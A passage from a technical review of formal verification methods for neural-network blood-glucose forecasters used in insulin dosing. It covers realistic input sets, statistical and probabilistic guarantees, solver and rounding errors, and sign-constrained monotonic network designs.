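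Maragno and colleagues faced a similar choice when they designed chemotherapy regimens from the results of 495 groups of patients in clinical trials. They formed the hull from the treatments alone, leaving out the characteristics of the patients and trials. One reason was that the characteristics included the year of each trial, so any trial later than those in the data would have fallen outside a hull that included them.

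Their hull still allowed only drug combinations that an earlier trial had used. Each drug has an input that is 1 if patients receive it and 0 if they don't. Averaging trials with different drugs would give fractions, which the solver isn't allowed to use, so it can only average trials with the same combination.

The same method would separate patients A and B. It would need only seven extra binary variables, one for each time, to record whether the patient took a bolus then. The average of the two patients would have two of these variables equal to 0.5, so the solver would have to reject it. However, some bolus times would have very few records, so their hulls would be small.

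### How VeriFlow describes likely inputs

A density model estimates how common different inputs are, so a verifier can restrict its search to the more common ones. Most density models contain calculations that are difficult for a solver, but *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents one that needs only weighted sums and ReLUs.

VeriFlow is a flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers, called latent variables, into data resembling the training records. There are as many latent variables as input features, and because the network is invertible, each input corresponds to exactly one set of latent values.

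The main building block is an additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, keeps the first and shifts the second by an amount that depends on the first:

- y₁ = x₁
- y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

Subtracting m(x₁) reverses the layer, because the layer leaves x₁ unchanged. Since m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear, meaning it follows a different linear formula in each region of its inputs. Other layers rescale or mix the variables, so that each can influence the others. A solver can handle the whole flow with the constraints it already uses for a forecasting network.

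The coupling layer moves points without changing volume, and the other layers scale volume by the same factor everywhere. The density of an input x is therefore a constant times the density of its latent point z, so the most likely inputs always come from the most likely latent points. A flow that scaled volume more in some regions than in others would not guarantee this.

The last step is to choose a latent distribution whose likely region has flat sides. With independent Laplace variables, the density is proportional to

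e^−(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|).

The density depends only on the sum of the variables' absolute values, called the L1 norm. The points with density above a given threshold are therefore those whose norm is below some radius r. They form an L1 norm ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions. Linear constraints describe it exactly: −tᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each variable, and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ r.

The radius determines what share of the distribution the set covers. For two latent variables, that share is 1 − (1 + r)e^−r, so a radius of 3.89 covers 90%.

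A small invented flow shows the result. Let c be the recent change in glucose and v the amount of insulin relative to the usual amount, both on a standard scale. Suppose the flow has learned that insulin tends to be higher when glucose is rising:

- c = z₁
- v = z₂ + max(0, z₁)

The 90% set then contains all inputs with |c| + |v − max(0, c)| ≤ 3.89. It includes high insulin with rising glucose (c = 2, v = 2), where the sum is 2, but excludes the same insulin level with falling glucose (c = −2, v = 2), where the sum is 4. Separate limits on c and v could exclude the second input only by excluding every input with c = −2 or every input with v = 2.

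This example also shows the conflict over unusual doses. An input with c = −2 and v = 1.8 has a total of 3.8 and is inside the set, but adding 0.2 to the insulin takes it outside. If both copies in the twin encoding must be typical, the verifier never tests this step. Requiring only the first copy to be typical allows the verifier to test it, but larger departures from the usual dose remain untested.

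A full flow for the 14 glucose and insulin inputs could learn that the flat history with two boluses is unlikely, because it is not limited to straight-line averages. But it could not leave a clean gap between basal and bolus doses. The norm ball is connected and the flow is continuous, so the set of likely inputs is connected too. If that set contains one input with no bolus and another with a 4-unit dose at the same time step, it also contains inputs with every dose in between, including doses of around 0.2 units, where M2 made its worst errors and training data are scarce.

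### What a probability threshold really covers

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested VeriFlow on handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They used a solver to find images that a simple classifier would label as a 7 or an 8 with low confidence. The solver returned noise without the flow, but returned images that looked like the digits when they limited its search to the densest region of the flow.

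That region held only 1% of the flow's distribution, so a proof over it would not apply to the other 99%. A medical device developer would want to cover far more.

Speed depended mainly on the size of the region. For small regions, proofs took seconds even for classifiers with 15 layers. For a larger region, the exact solver Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a problem that ERAN, which uses approximate bounds, finished in 20 milliseconds. These tests still covered only part of the 1% region, because ERAN's method could not represent the whole norm ball.

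The solver also tended to return poor images from the corners of the ball. The reason is easy to calculate for the Laplace distribution. At a corner, one latent variable has a very large value and the rest are zero. For 14 latent variables, the figures are:

| Share of the distribution covered | Radius | Chance that a given variable reaches this value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8 | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 13.7 | 1 in 860,000 |
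| 90% | 19.0 | 1 in 170 million |

The corners are among the points with the highest probability density, but almost no random samples land near them, so the flow has had little or no training data there. Abu Zaid and colleagues got better images from a latent distribution that puts more probability near the centre. They still describe setting these regions correctly as a major challenge.

The stated share also refers to the flow's own distribution, which may differ from that of real data. In their tests, the latent norms of digit images did not closely match the intended distribution. A developer of a glucose network could measure the difference by running the flow backwards on records from new patients and counting how many fall inside the radius. If a set meant to contain 90% of records contained only 60% of them, the threshold would be misleading.

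### Generators in front of the network

Other generative models can supply a verifier's inputs. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues placed a learned generator in front of the network and rewrote the property in terms of the generator's inputs. Existing tools could then search the combined network. The researchers tried seven tools on two networks with 93 models of the data. The counterexamples were much more representative of the data than those from an ordinary search, although performance varied between tools and models.

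Some generators have an input with a clear meaning. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses such a generator to check whether a vision network correctly reports the physical situation in its input images. In a similar set of problems from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle and four random values, and the verifier checks whether a second network recovers the distance. Each problem covers only small ranges of these five inputs.

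For glucose, the size and time of a meal could serve as such an input and help distinguish a sensible bolus from a strange one. But the generator would have to learn the effect of meals from the same incomplete logs that cause errors in forecasting networks.

A generator with few latent variables cannot produce every real input. If five numbers determine a history of 14 values, most recorded histories will differ at least slightly from anything the generator can produce, so a proof will not strictly cover them. A flow avoids this by having as many latent variables as inputs.

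A generator with a known latent distribution can help show how often a network is right. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025), a verifier finds boxes of latent values for which the output always meets a requirement. The latent variables are independent and normally distributed, so the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for its sides. A box from −2 to 2 in every variable covers 79% of the distribution for five variables but 52% for fourteen.

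If a verifier proved the insulin property on several non-overlapping boxes, adding their probabilities would give a minimum share of generated inputs on which the network responds correctly. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) proposes a related approach that tracks the inputs' probability distribution through the network layer by layer.

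### Activation patterns from the training data

An input set can also be defined by the network's neuron activations. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) recorded which neurons were active for the training images of each digit. It kept the neurons active for at least 99% of a digit's images and those inactive for at least 99%. The input set for that digit contains every input that puts these neurons in the same states.

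The constraints are p ≥ 0 for each neuron that must be active and p ≤ 0 for each that must be inactive, where p is the neuron's pre-activation. They also fix some of the solver's binary variables in advance, which makes verification easier.

For the digit 1, the researchers proved that no input with this pattern could receive any label other than 1. The pattern covered 84% of test images of that digit, and coverage for the other digits ranged from 71% to 82%. A looser pattern, which kept only the neurons that were in the same state for every training image, covered 99% of the test images of the digit 1, but the proof failed because the pattern also admitted misclassified inputs.

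In 2024, Geng and colleagues shortened the patterns by removing neurons that the proof did not need. One test used a classifier with four layers of 32 neurons on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset. The patterns for the two diagnoses shrank from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and their coverage of the test cases rose from about 80% to about 95%. Each case in that dataset is a single set of measurements, so this result does not show how patterns would work for a sequence of glucose readings and doses.

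Because the states of all the neurons together fix the network's slope, activation patterns also make part of a sensitivity check very simple. For the basic glucose network, the slopes for all fourteen inputs are

w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ contain a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A developer could run every patient record through the network, list the patterns and find each slope by multiplication, without a solver. This would show how often the slope has the wrong sign in the records, but only for the recorded doses and for changes too small to switch a neuron.

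The weakness is that very different inputs can have the same activation pattern. M2's two printed counterexamples may share one. If they do, no set based on such patterns can include the recorded history and exclude the zigzag.

### Sorting counterexamples after the search

A developer can instead verify over a broad input set and then check whether the counterexamples are realistic. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for test images, rejecting any that a generative model rates as too unlikely. This is simpler than encoding the generative model in the solver. But a solver normally returns only the worst case, and rejecting it does not show whether a realistic violation exists elsewhere. The developer would have to exclude the region around the rejected counterexample and search again.

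In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues proposed using a group of other networks, in place of a domain expert, to identify false alarms among counterexamples. In each counterexample, a small change to an image alters the label the classifier gives it. Sometimes the changed image does look like the new label, so the counterexample is a false alarm. They accepted a new label as reasonable if about 30% of the group chose it, which meant three of nine networks for handwritten digits and four of thirteen for CIFAR-10 photographs.

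They then inspected the counterexamples for one network of each kind by hand:

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False alarms according to the group | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, false alarms on inspection | 35 | 8 |
| All false alarms found on inspection | 79 | 35 |

The group therefore missed more than half of the false alarms for digits and about three quarters of those for photographs. It also dismissed some genuine errors (13 for digits and 4 for photographs), which is the worse mistake in a safety check.

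The method worked better when Afzal and colleagues built it into the search, restricting the verifier to labels that the group had not accepted for the original image. For the same digit network, 22 of 682 counterexamples (3%) were false alarms on inspection, compared with 11% before.

A group of glucose forecasters would be a poor substitute for an expert. Networks trained on similar records can make the same mistake, as most of the ordinary networks that Zhang and colleagues tested did, so a vote among the forecasters could dismiss a real violation as a false alarm.

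The expert's task is also different for glucose. Physiology already gives the correct direction of the response, so the expert has to judge whether a patient could produce the input. Kushner and colleagues made that judgement themselves for the zigzag history. A group of forecasters cannot supply that judgement, because forecasters predict what follows a history and don't assess whether the history is plausible.

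## What does each kind of check guarantee, and at what cost?

The checks described so far all search for an input on which extra insulin raises the forecast, but they search different sets of inputs. Passing a check on a wider set is a stronger guarantee, but a failure there is easier to dismiss because the input may not resemble any real patient's data. For networks as small as those in the 2020 study, it is practical to run the widest check first, and a developer needs the narrower ones mainly if the network fails it.

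| Input set | What a pass proves | What a failure proves | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological limits | No history within the limits, recorded or not, leads to a wrong response | The network is wrong on at least one input, which may be impossible | Manufacturers and regulators, who answer for patients outside the data |
| A modelled realistic set | The same for every input in the set, which may leave out real ones | The network is wrong on an input that resembles the data | Developers deciding which errors to fix first |
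| Recorded histories | The response is right after those histories, at every permitted dose | The network is wrong after glucose readings that a patient really had | Clinicians, and anyone who has to convince a sceptical developer |

A check that passes under physiological limits comes closest to covering future patients, though it misses cases such as the recorded drop from 72 to 43 mg/dL in five minutes. Testing on records tends to understate the worst case. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a study of networks that help run power grids, the proven bounds on the worst violations were larger than the largest violations on the test data. Some of that difference may come from loose bounds, but some may come from violations that the test data missed.

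A pass over a modelled set is harder to interpret because it depends on how well the model matches real patients.

### What would 10,800 passes say about the next patient?

A network could fail the check under physiological limits but pass on all 10,800 recorded histories. The proof would then cover only those histories, and any conclusion about new ones would be a statistical estimate. This case did not arise with the three networks here, because M1 and M2 failed the observed-history check and M3 passed the wider check under physiological limits.

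If a share p of all histories leads to a violation, then n independent histories all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10,800, this gives about 0.028%, or one history in 3,600. A sensor produces 288 readings a day, and each completes a new seven-reading history, so even this optimistic bound allows for one history with a possible violation per patient about every 12 days.

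The histories are not independent, however. Two that start five minutes apart share six of their seven readings, and even those from different weeks reflect the same patient's body, habits and pump settings. The most cautious approach is to count patients instead of histories. If all the histories from 24 patients pass, the same formula with n = 24 gives an upper bound of 11.7% on the share of patients who would have at least one violation in a similar set of histories.

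A standard correction from survey statistics gives values between these extremes. It divides the number of histories by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of histories per patient, here about 450. ρ measures how similar one patient's histories are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. The correction is only approximate for rare events, and the ρ of 0.05 used below is invented.

| Assumption | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
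|---|---|---|
| All histories are independent | 10,800 | 0.028% of histories |
| Histories from one patient are slightly alike (ρ = 0.05) | about 460 | 0.65% of histories |
| Each patient counts once | 24 | 11.7% of patients |

Testing more histories from the same 24 people would do little to improve the last figure. Lowering the bound to 1% of patients would require testing 299 patients without finding a violation. Testing all 497 people in the cohort that Isaac and Patel used, also without finding a violation, would lower it to 0.6%.

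All these bounds assume that the patients are a random sample of the people who will use the device, but clinical trial volunteers rarely are. The bounds also assume that the network was not trained on the histories used in the check. Most of the 10,800 histories probably came from the training data, which could make a pass look better than it should.

There is some evidence that this effect is small. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how much they could change each image before a classifier might get it wrong. For 12 networks that read handwritten digits, they found no statistically significant difference between training and test images. A glucose developer can avoid the question by keeping some patients out of training and running the check on their data.

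### How often, and by how much?

Bosman and colleagues also offer a better way to report such results. The usual score for an image classifier is the share of images whose label stays the same under every change below a fixed size. They argue that two networks with the same score can differ greatly, because one may barely pass on many images while the other passes easily. They therefore find the size of the largest provably safe change for each image and publish the distribution of these sizes.

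To find it, they run a verifier on several sizes of change at once and use the first answers to narrow the range. For 11 of the 12 digit networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If that shape held for new inputs, a developer could estimate how many would have very small safe changes. But the shape mostly disappeared in networks trained to resist such changes. For some larger networks, time-outs left too many values uncertain for a dependable distribution.

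The observed-history check needs no such search, since each program already returns the largest rise for its history. The full distribution of these rises would also help in choosing a repair. A network with a rise of 25 mg/dL after one history and none after the others needs a different repair from one with a rise of 5 mg/dL after half of the histories.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

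Probabilistic verification can prove bounds on how often a property fails over a modelled set of inputs. It takes a probability distribution over the inputs, divides them into boxes and runs an ordinary verifier on each box. The verifier proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and leaves the rest undecided. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure rate, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

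For example, suppose that in the toy network from the earlier sections, glucose is equally likely to take any value from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and insulin any value from 0 to 0.9 units. Suppose also that the verifier checks an insulin increase of exactly 0.1 units.

1. From 195 mg/dL upward, the extra insulin never raises the forecast. This box holds 56.9% of the probability.
2. Below 105 mg/dL, it always does. This box holds 18.1%.
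3. The remaining 25% is undecided, so the violation rate is between 18.1% and 43.1%.
4. Cutting the undecided box in half along both inputs gives four smaller boxes. One is safe, one is unsafe and two are still undecided, which narrows the range to between 24.3% and 36.8%.

Further cuts get closer to the true rate of 30.6%, which depends on the invented distribution of glucose levels.

The bounds hold with certainty for the stated distribution, unlike an estimate from random samples. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts violating inputs to within a chosen error, but only with a chosen level of confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) argues that medicine and other critical uses call for guarantees that hold with certainty. The *Report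 on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that statistical guarantees are hard to combine with reasoning about a larger system that includes ordinary software, and an insulin pump is such a system.

Checks that give certainty take more computing. Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Even so, their tool averaged 21 seconds on a set of problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

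The number of inputs matters more than it does in ordinary verification, because each extra input multiplies the ways to cut a box. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) place their cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, they bounded the probability of safe behaviour to ranges 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, in 47 to 386 seconds. On rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, the ranges were 8 to 65 points wide. The comparison is inexact because they let the tool stop earlier on the rocket problems, but a 65-point range is of little use.

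A glucose network with 14 inputs could be even harder, although its small number of neurons would help. The method Li and colleagues use also assumes normally distributed inputs. That assumption may be tolerable for glucose, but it describes insulin poorly because insulin is given in many tiny doses and occasional boluses.

### Extending a pass to nearby histories

If a network passes a check on recorded histories, a Lipschitz constant could extend that result to nearby inputs. The constant is a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r.

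Suppose the solver proves that, for one recorded glucose history and any permitted doses, an extra 0.1 units of insulin lowers the forecast by at least m. If L is a Lipschitz constant for this drop as the glucose history varies, then the drop is at least m − L·r for any history at distance r. The check therefore also passes for every history within a distance of m/L.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the same rule for classifiers, under which a label is safe if its lead over every other label exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the permitted change. The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray ran a version of it on a test set of 500,000 inputs.

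The rule needs a positive m, but the twin encoding allows a step of zero, which makes m zero. Fixing the step at 0.1 allows a positive m, but the extended guarantee then covers only steps that are multiples of 0.1, not a step of 0.05.

In the toy network at 250 mg/dL, an extra 0.1 units always lowers the forecast by 10 mg/dL. This response changes by at most 2 mg/dL for each 1 mg/dL change in glucose, so the passing result also holds within 5 mg/dL either way, from 245 to 255 mg/dL. The network actually responds correctly from 195 mg/dL upward. The Lipschitz bound misses most of this range because it assumes that the response worsens at the fastest possible rate as soon as glucose moves away from 250 mg/dL.

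With seven readings, the guarantee covers an even smaller error in each one. If a real network had the same m and L, an error of 2 mg/dL in every reading would fall slightly outside the guarantee, because the total distance is √(7 × 2²) ≈ 5.3 mg/dL.

A constant that holds only near the recorded history would usually be smaller and give a larger region. With a small network, though, it may be simpler to set limits around each history and use the MILP solver to search exactly within those limits.

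### Does a controller leave its training data behind?

The main argument for checking more than the recorded inputs is that a controller compares forecasts for doses that nobody has given yet. It picks the dose with the best forecast, so it tends to pick doses whose forecasts are wrongly favourable. Once the pump delivers such a dose, the dose becomes part of the network's next input, and the glucose readings it helped produce enter later inputs. A new controller can therefore create histories that earlier treatment never produced.

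*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, describes a controller that uses mixed-integer optimisation to choose both basal and bolus insulin. Its networks estimate a low, middle and high value for glucose 30 minutes ahead. The controller keeps the middle value near a target, the low value above 70 mg/dL and the high value below 210 mg/dL.

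Some of these networks were trained on data from 17 patients, with about 40 nights each. The patients' pumps could shut off insulin when they predicted low glucose, but could not otherwise adjust the dose. Dutta and colleagues dropped the first three hours of each night to limit the effects of evening meals and boluses. They also dropped every night on which a patient needed sugar for low glucose. The controller therefore had to choose among doses that rarely appeared in the training data, which also left out the worst outcomes.

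Dutta and colleagues ran one test in which a second network, trained on the same records, stood in for the patient. If both networks had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose, this test would not have revealed the error. They also ran tests on a physiological simulator, which does not have that weakness. Over 2,580 simulations, glucose was in range about 73% of the time.

The opposing argument is that developers should spend their limited time on failures that patients are likely to meet. A zigzag history may never occur, and retraining a network to handle one could make the network worse on other inputs. Kushner and colleagues take this side in wanting violations with a "high likelihood to be encountered in the field". But they also conclude that verification can make networks safer on patterns absent from the data, which requires inputs beyond the records.

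The observed-history check already addresses part of the controller argument because it lets insulin vary. It covers every dose the controller might evaluate after a recorded glucose history, as long as the other six doses are basal-sized. It doesn't cover new glucose histories caused by the controller's own doses. A developer could cover some of these by running the controller on a simulator and adding the resulting histories to the check, then repeating the check with real records after release.

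When resources are limited, it is better to run the wide check and choose which failures to repair than to skip the check. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) recommends formal verification for safety-critical uses, even though it is resource-intensive, and less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. An insulin controller is clearly safety-critical, and verifying a network of 16 neurons takes few resources.

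### Counting the programs

Under physiological limits, each network needs 14 programs, one to find the largest rise and one to find the largest fall for each of seven insulin positions. Over the recorded histories, the same searches take 14 × 10,800 = 151,200 programs. If the verifier also solves each 0.1-unit stretch of the 5-unit dose range separately, both totals are multiplied by 50.

Kushner and colleagues report no solving times. Wang and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds for a fuel-consumption network with the same number of hidden neurons. At that rate, 14 programs would take 11 seconds and 151,200 would take about 34 hours on one machine. The 34-hour estimate is probably too high, because fixing the glucose readings makes each program smaller. The programs are also independent, so 16 machines could finish in about two hours.

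A developer can also skip much of this work. Only the largest rise can break the rule, so a pass-or-fail check needs only half the searches and can stop at the first violation. If the network has already passed under physiological limits, every recorded history within those limits also passes, so the solver needs to examine only the exceptions, such as histories with a step above 25 mg/dL.

For larger networks, one wide program may never finish, while thousands of small ones still do. An observed-history check may then be the only exact check available, although its guarantee is narrower.

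### Can the solver itself be wrong?

The proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used academic solver, notes that virtually all MILP solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver treats a switch value of a = 0.000001 as zero. In the ReLU encoding, the constraint z ≤ u·a then lets an inactive neuron output up to a millionth of the bound u. That is harmless if u is 400, but if u is a million, a neuron that should output 0 can output 1. Tight bounds therefore make the result more accurate as well as faster to compute.

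A false violation is easy to catch by running the network on the reported inputs, but a false pass produces no input to test.

False passes are probably rare. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked an academic solver's decisions in exact arithmetic and found no errors in the vast majority of cases. The errors it did find occurred on numerically difficult problems and typically affected fewer than ten branches of the search. In a safety proof, however, one wrongly discarded branch could contain the only violation.

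Developers who need more certainty have several options. SCIP 10.0 can solve MILPs in exact arithmetic and write a certificate that separate software can check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes similar certificates for neural network verifiers, with a checking time proportional to the size of the problem. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that, with enough precision and suitable tolerances, a common method for linear programs follows the same steps in rounded arithmetic as in exact arithmetic. The precision needed depends on the problem.

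### A verified network on a real device

Even a correct proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas real devices round after each operation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls the assumption of exact arithmetic unrealistic for actual hardware.

Murray looked for inputs on which rounding makes a proof false. Murray found such inputs for three image classifiers that use ordinary 32-bit numbers, but only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray found none among the original test images at the normal sizes of change.

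Murray deliberately altered the weights of a digit classifier to add a huge constant inside the network and subtract it again later. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and a formally verified checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the label.

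The order of operations can also change the result. Slides by Continental (2026), a car-parts manufacturer, give the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the two ones first gives 2⁵³ + 2, but adding them to the large number one at a time gives 2⁵³, because each addition rounds back down. If the verifier computes its bounds using the first order and the device uses the second, the device's output lies outside the proven range.

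This kind of rounding is a minor concern for an ordinary glucose network. Near a forecast of 150 mg/dL, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00002 apart, and no dosing decision depends on a difference that small. A sensible property would allow the forecast to rise by a small amount, such as 0.01 mg/dL. Deliberate tampering matters mainly to a regulator or manufacturer that receives a network from someone else.

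Another advantage of M3 is that rounding cannot make its forecast rise as insulin rises, provided the device performs the operations in the same order each time. This is because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and each step in M3's calculation moves in only one direction as insulin rises. An unconstrained network lacks this protection because its correct response may depend on large positive and negative effects cancelling out.

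Quantisation, which a manufacturer may use to save memory and power, stores a network's numbers as small integers and can do more damage. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which multiplies each integer by a common scale factor to recover an approximate value. With 8 bits, a dose range of 0 to 5 units has 256 levels, about 0.02 units apart. Doses of 0.015 and 0.025 units become the same input, so the network cannot respond to the difference between them. It can still pass a δ-monotonicity check on those doses, because the check allows a lack of response.

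Quantising a network's weights produces a different network, so the original proof no longer applies directly. A bound on the quantisation error can extend the proof to the quantised network. If that error is at most e for any input, the difference between two forecasts changes by at most 2e. A network that originally lowered its forecast by at least 2e after each extra 0.1 units will still never raise it after quantisation. For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) detect inputs on which the original and quantised networks might disagree and correct the quantised network's output. Their method guarantees the same label as the original network and reduces computation by an average factor of 3.8.

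The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run on the device. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such programs. In its best set-up, ESBMC gave correct verdicts on 162 and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave correct verdicts on more than twice as many, but also reported between 25 and 121 errors that did not exist, depending on the set-up. PeSCo passed between 10 and 27 faulty programs, which is a more dangerous mistake. For now, a developer would do better to verify the network with a specialised tool, leave a margin for rounding, and run every counterexample and a large set of patient records on the device itself.

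## Can a network be built so that the property always holds?

Yes, and it is easy for networks as small as those in the 2020 study. If a developer restricts the signs of certain weights, extra insulin cannot raise the glucose forecast, whatever the other inputs are. The guarantee covers only the direction of the response, and it is much harder to obtain for a model that simulates glucose step by step instead of forecasting it once.

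### The sign rule

The guarantee for M3, the network that passed the 2020 check, comes from a constraint on its weights. Kushner and colleagues multiply the weights along each path that runs from an insulin input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output, and they require the product to be zero or negative.

M3's split layout gives insulin its own neurons in the first layer, so three restrictions are enough:

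- Weights from insulin to the first layer are zero or negative.
- Weights into the second layer are zero or positive.
- Weights into the output are zero or positive.

Weights from glucose to the first layer can have either sign. Whenever a training step gives a constrained weight the forbidden sign, the training program sets that weight to zero.

The proof takes four steps. Suppose one insulin dose goes up and every other input stays the same.

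1. The input to each insulin neuron falls or stays the same, because the weight is not positive. A ReLU never reverses a change, so the neuron's output also falls or stays the same.
2. The glucose neurons receive no insulin, so their outputs stay the same.
3. Each second-layer neuron adds up these outputs, and its weights are not negative. Its input and output therefore fall or stay the same.
4. The forecast adds up the second-layer outputs in the same way, so it falls or stays the same.

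This argument does not depend on the input set, so it holds for zigzag histories, two boluses in half an hour and doses of any size.

The path rule also works without the split layout. For any pattern of active neurons, the forecast's slope with respect to insulin is the sum of the weight products along the active paths. If no product is positive, no pattern has a positive slope, and because the forecast is continuous, it cannot rise as insulin increases.

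The toy network from the earlier sections breaks the rule on the path through its second neuron, h₂ = max(0, v − g + 1), which has an insulin weight of +1 and an output weight of 2. Setting the insulin weight to zero turns the neuron into max(0, 1 − g). At 80 mg/dL, increasing insulin from 0 to 0.1 units then lowers the forecast from 120 to 110 mg/dL, whereas the original network raised it to 130.

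### What the rule costs

M3 was almost as accurate as the unconstrained M1. It matched M1's RMSE, and its share of forecasts within 20% of the recorded value was two percentage points lower. The comparison used one trained network of each design, so even that difference could be due to chance.

The loss of flexibility is easier to describe. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, so their graphs can bend upward but never downward. M3 is also convex, because negative weights in the first layer do not affect convexity. Each extra unit of insulin can therefore lower M3's forecast by no more than the previous unit did. That may suit a drug whose effect levels off, but M3 could not represent a drug that has little effect until the dose passes a threshold.

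M3 is also convex in glucose, for no obvious physiological reason. Part of this restriction is unnecessary, because the proof needs non-negative second-layer weights only for the insulin neurons. A developer could leave the weights from the glucose neurons free. The general path rule allows even more shapes. For example, −max(0, v − 1) has a positive weight followed by a negative one, and it doesn't respond to insulin until the dose passes 1 unit.

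A more serious problem is that a network can satisfy the sign rule and still get the effect of insulin wrong. In the invented meal example from the first section, any weights a for food and b for insulin with 10a + b = 20 fit the records perfectly. The sign rule excludes a = 1 and b = +10, but it still allows a = 2 and b = 0, which gives insulin no effect.

If the records leave out meals, training on them pushes the insulin weight upward, and the training program keeps resetting it to zero. This may be why M3 responded less strongly to insulin than the other two networks. If a network did not respond to insulin at all, the dosing formula from the first section would never recommend any.

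### Personal models for one to four hours ahead

Kushner and colleagues used the same design for the personal models in *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*. Each network has two layers of 16 neurons, and insulin again has its own neurons in the first layer. The insulin inputs go back three hours instead of 30 minutes. The other inputs are the carbohydrate eaten in the past hour, the time of day, the change in glucose over half an hour, and four numbers that describe the shape of the past hour's glucose curve.

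For patients whose own records offered too little variety, the researchers first trained a network on everyone's data and then retrained only its last layer on the patient's. The table gives the average RMSE for the 24 participants in mg/dL:

| Minutes ahead | 60 | 90 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last reading | 37 | 47 | 53 | 65 | 69 |
| Trained on the patient's data alone | 32 | 39 | 45 | 49 | 49 |
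| With retraining for some patients | 28 | 33 | 38 | 40 | 43 |

The advantage over the naive rule grew from 9 mg/dL at one hour to 26 mg/dL at four hours, so a sign-constrained network can make useful long-range forecasts. On the Clarke error grid, a standard chart that sorts errors by their likely effect on treatment, at least 93% of forecasts were clinically acceptable at every horizon. The share of potentially dangerous forecasts rose from 3% at one hour to 7% at three and four hours.

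The study did not compare these networks with unconstrained ones, so we don't know how much the constraint reduces accuracy at long horizons. The reduction may be smaller than at short horizons, because after four hours insulin has had time to lower glucose and the data should conflict less with the correct sign.

A developer can easily misapply such constraints during retraining. Retraining changes the weights into the output, so the proof holds only if the training program keeps removing negative values at that stage. Anyone can check that none remain by reading the signs of the 16 weights.

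A second problem is that Kushner and colleagues describe every input except insulin as having a positive influence. That is right for carbohydrate, but the time of day enters the model as a sine and a cosine. The sine is 1 at 6 a.m. and −1 at 6 p.m., and the cosine is 0 at both times. Taken literally, the constraint would prevent the model from forecasting higher glucose at 6 p.m. than at 6 a.m. when the other inputs are equal.

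Researchers have continued to design networks whose forecasts rise with carbohydrate and fall with insulin. Calzavara set out to develop one in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes*, and Calzavara, Prendin and others followed in 2026 with PhyNet, a monotonic glucose network.

### Training freely and verifying afterwards

The sign rule is sufficient but not necessary. A network can have some paths with the wrong sign and still respond correctly everywhere, as long as other paths always outweigh them. Liu and colleagues search for such networks by alternating between training and verification:

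1. Train an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. At each training step, the program measures the slopes at 1,024 new random points from the whole input range.
2. Use a MILP solver to find the worst slope anywhere in that range.
3. If the worst slope has the wrong sign, multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. Otherwise, stop.

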